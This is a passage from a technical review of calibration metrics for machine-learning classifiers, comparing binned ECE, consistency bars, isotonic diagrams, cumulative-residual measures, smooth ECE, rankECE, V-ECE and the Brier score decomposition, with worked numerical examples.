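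Other results are more encouraging. In *CALIBER* (2026), models trained to state their confidence on mathematics problems stayed better calibrated than the alternatives on graduate-level science questions and trivia. The paper interprets its results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, separately because the shift was so extreme. Some rival methods were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones but had higher calibration errors, so accuracy and the ability to spot mistakes do not show which model is better calibrated. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tuned Llama3-8B on easy school science questions and tested it on harder science and common-sense questions. Its method remained well calibrated on the harder questions, and on corrupted images it had a lower ECE than most of its rivals at every level of corruption.

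### Few labels, moving edges and averages

New data often come with few labels, and small samples raise ECE by chance. In the mammography task of Roschewitz and colleagues, one shifted dataset has 108,369 images and another has 498. With 15 equal-mass bins and confidences near 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.004 on the larger dataset and 0.055 on the smaller one. A reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that calibration is much worse on the scanner that produced the smaller dataset. Recomputing the ECE on random subsets of 498 images from the larger dataset would make the comparison fair. The monotonic sweep is a less reliable remedy, because its main assumption may fail under shift.

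Formal guarantees need far more labels than most users will have. Afrin and Shihab derived a test that rejects a recalibration when its error on the new domain must exceed some limit. For a single recalibration at 95 percent confidence, with 16 labels from each domain, the allowance for chance is about 2.4. Calibration error cannot exceed 1, so the test can never reject a recalibration with that few labels. With 1,024 labels from each domain, the allowance is still 0.30, and the test detected only 13 percent of failures in their experiments.

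Equal-mass bins create a different problem, because their edges move with the data. Before the shift, one of the ten equal-mass bins held Model A's 20 predictions at 0.55 and 80 at 0.85, which gave an MCE of 0.12. After the shift, 300 predictions at 0.55 fill three bins, and the MCE rises to 0.40 although the calibration curve is the same. The ECE still rises from 0.021 to 0.139, but every bin has a weight of 0.1 before and after, so the whole increase appears in the formula as larger gaps. Separating changes in the gaps from changes in the weights requires setting the edges on the old data, keeping them for the new data, and checking that no bin has become too empty to use.

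An average ECE over many shifts can hide a serious failure. For example, one model might have an ECE of 0.04 on each of 80 kinds of corruption, while another has an ECE of 0.02 on 76 of them and 0.40 on the other four. The second model has the lower average, 0.039, but would be dangerous for anyone whose data resemble one of those four. Pooling all the shifted data before binning can hide even more, because a model that is underconfident under mild shift and overconfident under severe shift can have a pooled ECE near zero.

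The benchmark of Nakai and colleagues contains a real example. On corrupted images, their calibration measures as a group had an average score of 0.36 for one network design but 0.04 and 0.09 for the other two. Even for the first design, many measures did no better than chance at ordering networks that differed in learning rate. Ovadia and colleagues guarded against this problem by plotting the lowest and highest ECE over the 16 types of distortion at each intensity.

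## Measures and diagrams that avoid fixed bins

Most of the problems described so far come from the number of bins, where their edges fall and how few predictions some of them hold. Researchers have proposed diagrams that show the resulting uncertainty, and measures that don't use fixed bins. The proof that no finite sample can determine the true calibration error of an arbitrary model still applies to all of them. They replace the choice of bins with other assumptions, which are sometimes easier to defend.

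### Bars and steps on the reliability diagram

Bröcker and Smith add consistency bars to the diagram to show how far a point based on, say, only 20 predictions would stray by chance, which the count printed beside it does not show. The simplest version reuses the noise-floor simulation, drawing every outcome at random with the stated probability, but records the proportion of right answers in each bin. After a thousand runs, each bin gets a bar that covers the middle 90 percent of its results.

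For Models A and B, which have the same confidences, the bars are also the same:

| Confidence | Predictions | Consistency bar | A: accuracy | B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 900 | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 80 | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Each model has one point outside its bar. Model A's is at 0.55 and Model B's is at 0.95, although B's gap is the same size at all three confidences. ECE and MCE do not show which points fall outside their bars.

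The bars still depend on the bins, and each covers only its own bin. With 15 bins and 90 percent bars, a perfectly calibrated model has a 79 percent chance of at least one point falling outside its bar. When a bar is long, a point inside it is weak evidence of calibration. The bar at 0.55, for example, is long enough to include an accuracy of only 40 percent.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show how much the number of bins can matter in a small sample. They plotted fewer than a hundred daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams look very different, and a sparse bin gives the ten-bin diagram a sharp spike near a forecast of 0.25.

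Their remedy is to let the data choose the bins through isotonic regression, the method that some researchers use for recalibration. It assumes that the true frequency of rain never falls as the forecast rises. The procedure sorts the forecasts and starts with each one in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher observed frequency than the next one up, it merges the two, and it continues until the frequencies never fall. Here is an example with eight forecasts:

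| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Estimated frequency | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The wet day at 0.2 comes before two dry ones, so those three days merge into a group with a frequency of 1/3. The dry day at 0.8 merges with the two wet days before it. Each group is a horizontal step on the diagram. In the Niamey data, one step covers a leading European weather model's forecasts from about 0.40 to 0.81, but it rained on only 48 percent of the days with those forecasts.

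Dimitriadis and colleagues add either consistency bands around the diagonal, which show where a calibrated forecaster's steps would usually fall, or confidence bands around the steps, which show where the true curve may lie. In simulations, their diagram estimated the true curve more accurately than every binned alternative at every sample size, including equal-mass bins whose number grew with the sample. But all the simulated forecasts were perfectly calibrated, so the true curve was always the diagonal and the assumption of a rising curve always held.

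Where the curve falls, isotonic regression flattens it. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that the method can then give suboptimal results. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) treats the flat segments as a useful sign of poor reliability. This works when the curve falls over a long range, but if a model alternates between overconfidence and underconfidence at neighbouring confidences, the method merges these errors into short steps close to the diagonal, which hides them much as ordinary bins do.

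Isotonic recalibration also can only be tested on data that was not used to fit the steps. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that replacing each forecast with the height of its step always gives a calibration error of zero on the data used for the fit.

### Adding up the residuals

A different kind of diagram needs no groups at all. Sort the predictions from lowest to highest confidence, and keep a running sum of their residuals (outcome minus confidence), divided by the number of predictions:

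Cₖ = (1/n)(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues plot Cₖ against k/n, the share of predictions included so far. The slope of the line between any two points is the average gap for the predictions between them. A flat stretch therefore means good calibration, and a falling one means overconfidence.

Model A's line falls to −0.008 over the first 2 percent of the plot, a slope of −0.40. It falls more gently over the next 8 percent and is almost flat over the last 90 percent, ending at −0.021. Model B's line falls at a constant slope of −0.05. Every prediction takes up the same width, so a reader can see both how large a gap is and how many predictions share it. A reliability diagram needs added counts to show both.

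Two numbers summarize the plot. The maximum is the line's greatest distance from zero, which statisticians call the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. The range is the distance between its highest and lowest points, counting the starting point at zero, and is also known as the Kuiper statistic. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that the range has a simple meaning: among all runs of neighbouring predictions, it is the largest value of

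share of predictions in the run × |average gap in the run|.

MCE does not account for the share of predictions in each bin. The 20 predictions that give Model A an MCE of 0.40 move its running sum by only 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008. Apart from small fluctuations that depend on the order of right and wrong answers, the maximum and the range are both 0.021 for Model A and 0.050 for Model B.

These are also the models' ECEs. In *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) prove that, with unlimited data, the maximum equals the true ECE whenever all the gaps have the same sign. They measured a maximum of 4.75 percent for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, close to the ECE of 4.60 percent that Guo and colleagues reported for another ResNet-110.

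The measures differ when the gap changes sign. Suppose the gap is −0.09 in the third of predictions with the lowest confidences, +0.18 in the middle third and −0.09 in the top third. The running sum goes from 0 to −0.03, up to +0.03 and back to 0. The maximum is 0.03, the range is 0.06 and the ECE is 0.12. The difference grows as the sign changes more often. If 50 equal stretches alternate between overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size, the range is a fiftieth of the ECE.

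For a perfectly calibrated model, the running sum varies only because of noise. In large samples, its expected maximum is about 1.25σ and its expected range about 1.60σ, where σ = √(Σ p(1 − p))/n. With 1,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, the expected maximum is 0.016 and the expected range is 0.020. The noise floor for ECE is higher, at 0.039 with 15 bins and 0.078 with 60.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues conclude that binned errors are "unreliable and largely unusable", but their simulations support a narrower claim. With 16 predictions in every bin, binned errors could hardly distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated data, while the cumulative measures did so easily. That bin size divides their sample of 32,768 into 2,048 bins, far more than anyone would normally use. The rule derived from Futami and Fujisawa's bound would give about 74 bins.

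Their tests on real images gave more balanced results. They used a ResNet-18 and the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Because these are training images, the results show how the measures behave but not how well the network is calibrated on new photographs. For single classes of about 1,300 images, the binned errors varied enormously with the number of bins. For all classes together they were fairly stable, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues accept that they could be decent measures there. The maximum and range of the running sum for all classes were both 0.033, or 112 times σ, so the miscalibration was certain but modest. The plot also showed that the network was well calibrated on the third of images with confidences of at least 0.97.

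The cumulative measures have no settings to adjust. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues (2022) point out that an analyst can choose bins that give a convenient result, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* also describes the lack of settings as an advantage for checking compliance with regulations. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) uses the range for the reasons given in the 2022 paper. A user still has to choose between the maximum and the range, and neither number shows where on the confidence scale the miscalibration occurs.

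Gupta and colleagues also used the running sum to recalibrate, fitting a smooth curve (a spline) to the running total of correct answers and taking its slope as the corrected confidence. On nine of 13 image networks, this gave a lower Kolmogorov-Smirnov error than temperature scaling. The comparison favours the spline somewhat, because it fits the same kind of curve that the error is based on, although they report that it also did well on other measures. Some of the differences are also tiny. On SVHN the errors were 0.556 percent for the spline and 0.552 percent for temperature scaling, and on CIFAR-10 even a perfectly calibrated network with confidences near 0.95 would have an expected error of about 0.27 percent.

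### Smoothing across neighbouring confidences

Bins treat two predictions as either fully comparable or not comparable at all. Smoothing lets a prediction's influence fade with distance instead. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, calculate their measure as follows:

1. Choose a width σ (unrelated to the σ for the running sum).
2. Spread each prediction's residual over nearby confidences with a bell curve of that width. Fold back any part that falls below 0 or above 1.
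3. Add up the spread residuals at each point of the scale, letting opposite signs cancel, and divide by n.
4. Take the absolute value at every point and integrate over the scale.

A larger bandwidth σ allows more cancellation, so the result never rises as σ grows. The result equals σ at exactly one value, which Błasiok and Nakkiran report as the smooth ECE. Because this condition sets the bandwidth, the user doesn't choose one. A badly miscalibrated model gets more smoothing than a well-calibrated one.

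This removes the jump that affects ordinary ECE. In the example with one negative and one positive input, moving the two confidences from 1/2 to 0.4999 and 0.5001 raises the true ECE from zero to almost 0.5. The smooth ECE rises to only about 0.006. In general, if d is the average distance from the model's confidences to those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model, Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that

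d/2 ≤ smooth ECE ≤ 2√d.

The bounds are loose. A smooth ECE of 0.05 means that d lies somewhere between about 0.0006 and 0.10.

Smoothing doesn't remove the noise floor. For a perfectly calibrated binary model with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, a normal approximation gives an expected smooth ECE of about 0.030 on 1,000 predictions and 0.014 on 10,000, compared with 0.038 and 0.012 for ECE with 15 equal-width bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran's opening example has a smooth ECE of 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016, and a binned ECE of 0.161, but these values don't show which is closer to the true ECE.

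Smooth ECE is also an average, so it can hide a small group of very bad predictions. Gaps that all have the same sign do not cancel at any smoothing width, so Models A and B have smooth ECEs of 0.021 and 0.050, the same as their ordinary ECEs.

Błasiok and Nakkiran acknowledge that other tools can be better in special cases. For example, if a forecaster uses only multiples of 10 percent, one group per value makes sense. For the model that answers 90, 95 or 100, one group per value gives an ECE of 0.066. The smooth ECE is lower, about 0.047, because smoothing mixes the underconfident answers at 90 with the overconfident ones at 95.

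The remaining choice is how to measure distance between confidences. The standard version treats 0.001 and 0.01 as close together, although the second risk is ten times the first. Błasiok and Nakkiran extend the theory to other distances, including differences in log-odds, which would place them further apart. The noise-based version of ECE from Chidambaram and colleagues involves a similar choice, because the amount of noise acts as a bandwidth.

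A smoothed diagram can also make it hard to see how informative the predictions are. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found smooth ECE plots awkward for comparing histogram binning with isotonic regression, because they don't show how well each method's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper recommends plotting this separation alongside the calibration curve.

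### Multiplying neighbouring residuals

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, uses neither bins nor bandwidths. It sorts the predictions by confidence, multiplies each residual by the next one, and averages the products.

For two neighbouring predictions with a confidence of 0.8, the product of the residuals is 0.04 if both are right, −0.16 if one is right and 0.64 if both are wrong. If the true accuracy is 0.8, these cases have probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the average product is zero. If the true accuracy is 0.7, the probabilities are 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, and the average product is 0.01, which is the square of the 0.1 gap between confidence and accuracy. Squaring a single residual would add the noise in that outcome to the result, but the noise in two separate outcomes averages out when their residuals are multiplied.

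The measure therefore estimates the squared calibration error without an upward bias. Chatterjee and Barber prove that its expected value lies between zero and the true squared error. It falls short of the true squared error by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap between accuracy and confidence along the scale.

In one of their examples, a model's gap switches between +0.2 and −0.2, completing 25 full swings across the scale, so the true squared error is 0.04. The binned squared error is at most 0.016 with any ten bins and unlimited data, while the expected rankECE is at least 0.038 with 10,000 predictions. The running sum would be a poor way to detect this error, because its range without noise would be only about 0.004, less than the 0.0075 that noise alone would produce.

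Because rankECE is sensitive to every pattern of miscalibration, it is worse at detecting simple ones. Suppose a model's confidence is always 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.75. On 1,000 predictions, the running sum ends near −0.05, about four standard deviations from zero. The expected rankECE is 0.0025, but its standard deviation is about 0.005, so chance could easily hide the error.

Chatterjee and Barber found that rankECE was closer to the true squared error than binned estimates were in simulations with a smooth curve, a curve with ten spikes and a curve that oscillated faster and faster. They tried four rules for choosing the number of bins. Using ten bins missed the fast oscillations, and using one bin for every 20 predictions gave estimates that stayed too high. RankECE was also more accurate when they tested four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, drawing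 samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews.

These comparisons used binned estimates with no correction for noise, although the debiased estimator would have removed much of their upward bias. For the review classifiers, the reference value was a debiased binned error computed on 50,000 reviews. The test therefore shows that rankECE handles sampling noise well, but not that it detects errors hidden inside the reference bins.

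The measure has no setting to tune, but it fixes the exponent at 2, which gives large gaps extra weight. Model B does better on it than Model A, with a squared error of 0.0025 against 0.0035. The measure would still not detect gaps that change sign between one prediction and the next, and it needs an extended version for models that give the same confidence to more than one prediction.

### Turning the estimate into a classification problem

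Several of these measures multiply each residual by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the confidence, average the products, and take the largest average that the permitted weights can produce. They differ in which weights they permit, and therefore in which errors they can detect. With unlimited data and any weights permitted, the largest average is the true ECE. The best weights are then +1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident. If the weights must be 1 on one stretch of the scale and 0 elsewhere, the largest average, ignoring sign, is the range of the running sum. If the weights must change slowly with confidence, the largest average is a smooth calibration error.

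Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, learn the weights from data. They divide the test set into five parts and take each part in turn:

1. Fit a recalibration method on the other four parts.
2. For each prediction in the remaining part, check whether the method would raise or lower the confidence.
3. Add the residual if it would raise the confidence, and subtract it if it would lower it.

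The estimated ECE is this average, or zero if the average is negative. Suppose the model gives 100 predictions a confidence of 0.8 and gets 70 right. Their residuals add up to −10. If the recalibration method lowers the confidence, the estimate is 10/100 = 0.10, which is the correct gap between confidence and accuracy. The estimate is the same whether the method lowers the confidence to 0.7 or to 0.79, because it depends only on the direction of the change. Estimating ECE therefore becomes a problem of classifying whether the true accuracy lies above or below each confidence.

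If the method chooses the wrong side, the estimate is too low. Before negative values are replaced, the estimate can never be too high on average, because the method chooses the side without using the outcomes that later check it. Ordinary ECE has the opposite bias, since it uses the same outcomes to find the sign of each bin's gap and to measure its size. The method can also estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which ECE and MCE cannot.

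Berta and colleagues ran the broadest head-to-head test of these estimators. They took 176 binary classifiers of tabular data, trained another model to predict real outcomes from each classifier's confidences, and used its predictions as the true calibration curve. They then drew new outcomes from this curve, so the true error was known. For the absolute calibration error, which ECE estimates, the results were close:

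- V-ECE with beta calibration, a simple three-parameter recalibration method, was slightly but significantly the most accurate.
- The default V-ECE tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-mass bins.
- The default V-ECE was significantly more accurate than ECE with 15 equal-width bins and than smooth ECE, although smooth ECE is not designed to estimate this quantity.

The median estimate from the default V-ECE was 84 percent of the true error. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same outcomes overestimated it in 69 to 98 percent of trials. Yet estimators of that kind did better than V-ECE at ranking the eight classifiers on each dataset by binary ECE. A biased estimator can still rank models well if its bias is similar for all of them.

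V-ECE had a clearer advantage in measuring calibration across all the probabilities of a model with many classes, where bins become impractical. It was the most accurate of five estimators on all three multiclass errors tested. However, the researchers who ran the test also proposed V-ECE, and their reference curves come from a fitted model that may be rougher than reality. Many of the binary classifiers were nearly calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, so the binary results mostly concern small errors.

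The user must choose a recalibration method. The default applies temperature scaling, then fits a small number of decision trees to correct the remaining miscalibration. The choice mattered little for binary ECE, because even crude methods often identify whether a prediction is too high or too low. It mattered more for squared errors, because the recalibrated value itself must be accurate.

### The Brier score and its parts

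A proper scoring rule avoids estimating the calibration curve. The Brier score, the best-known example, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 or 0. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability q, the expected score for stating p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. A forecaster therefore does best, on average, by stating the true probability.

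When predictions fall into groups with identical confidences, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = Σ wᵢgᵢ² − Σ wᵢ(accᵢ − acc)² + acc(1 − acc),

where acc is the overall accuracy or, in a binary task, the overall positive rate. The calibration part comes first and is the squared calibration error. The discrimination part, which lowers the score, is larger when outcomes differ more between groups. The uncertainty part depends only on the overall rate.

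Two rain forecasters show how calibration and the score can disagree. It rains on 30 percent of days. One forecaster always says 0.3, and the other says 0.8 before every wet day and 0.2 before every dry one:

| Forecaster | ECE | Calibration part | Discrimination part | Uncertainty part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

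The second forecaster has a far better Brier score than the first but far worse calibration. It gives only two numbers, and anyone who learned which outcome follows each one could use them to forecast perfectly.

When confidences are continuous, splitting the score into parts such as calibration and discrimination usually requires bins, and the parts then no longer add up exactly. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead use isotonic regression and define the calibration part as the original score minus the score after isotonic recalibration. In the example with eight forecasts, recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.167, so the calibration part is 0.058. Always forecasting the overall rate of 1/2 would score 0.25, so the discrimination part is 0.25 − 0.167 = 0.083. The parts add up exactly and are never negative, and the same method works for other proper scoring rules.

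For the Niamey rain forecasts, the split gives a diagnosis that the score alone would hide:

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration part | Discrimination part | Uncertainty part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Weather model, statistically adjusted | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Logistic model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

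The European model scores worse than a constant forecast of the overall rate, which would score 0.244. But it is second best at separating wet days from dry ones, so its main problem is calibration. The sample is too small for the difference between 0.017 and 0.018 to be meaningful. The calibration parts are probably all somewhat too high, because isotonic regression fits some of the noise in the same outcomes used for scoring.

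One argument for reporting the Brier score is that it needs no bins, and its average over a test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected score. It also lets users compare recalibration methods without estimating calibration. Suppose two methods adjust the same binary model and, like temperature scaling, never map different confidences to the same value. Neither method changes how well the confidences separate the cases, so the expected difference between their Brier scores equals the difference between their true squared calibration errors. This shortcut is not exact for top-label confidence with many classes, because temperature scaling can then change the order of the confidences.

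The argument against it, which Gupta and colleagues make, is that the score mixes calibration with classification error. Models A and B show how calibration can get lost in the mixture:

| Model | Calibration part | Discrimination part | Uncertainty part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0035 | 0.0133 | 0.0794 | 0.0696 |
| B | 0.0025 | 0.0037 | 0.1025 | 0.1013 |

Model A has the better Brier score despite its larger calibration part, mostly because it is more accurate. When the outcome is whether the top answer was right, the uncertainty part changes with accuracy, so it differs between models even on the same test set. The discrimination part is also misleading here, because 0.0116 of Model A's 0.0133 comes from its 20 predictions at 0.55, which are wrong much more often than the rest. The specialist who receives those 20 cases could not tell from the Brier score how far to trust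 those predictions.
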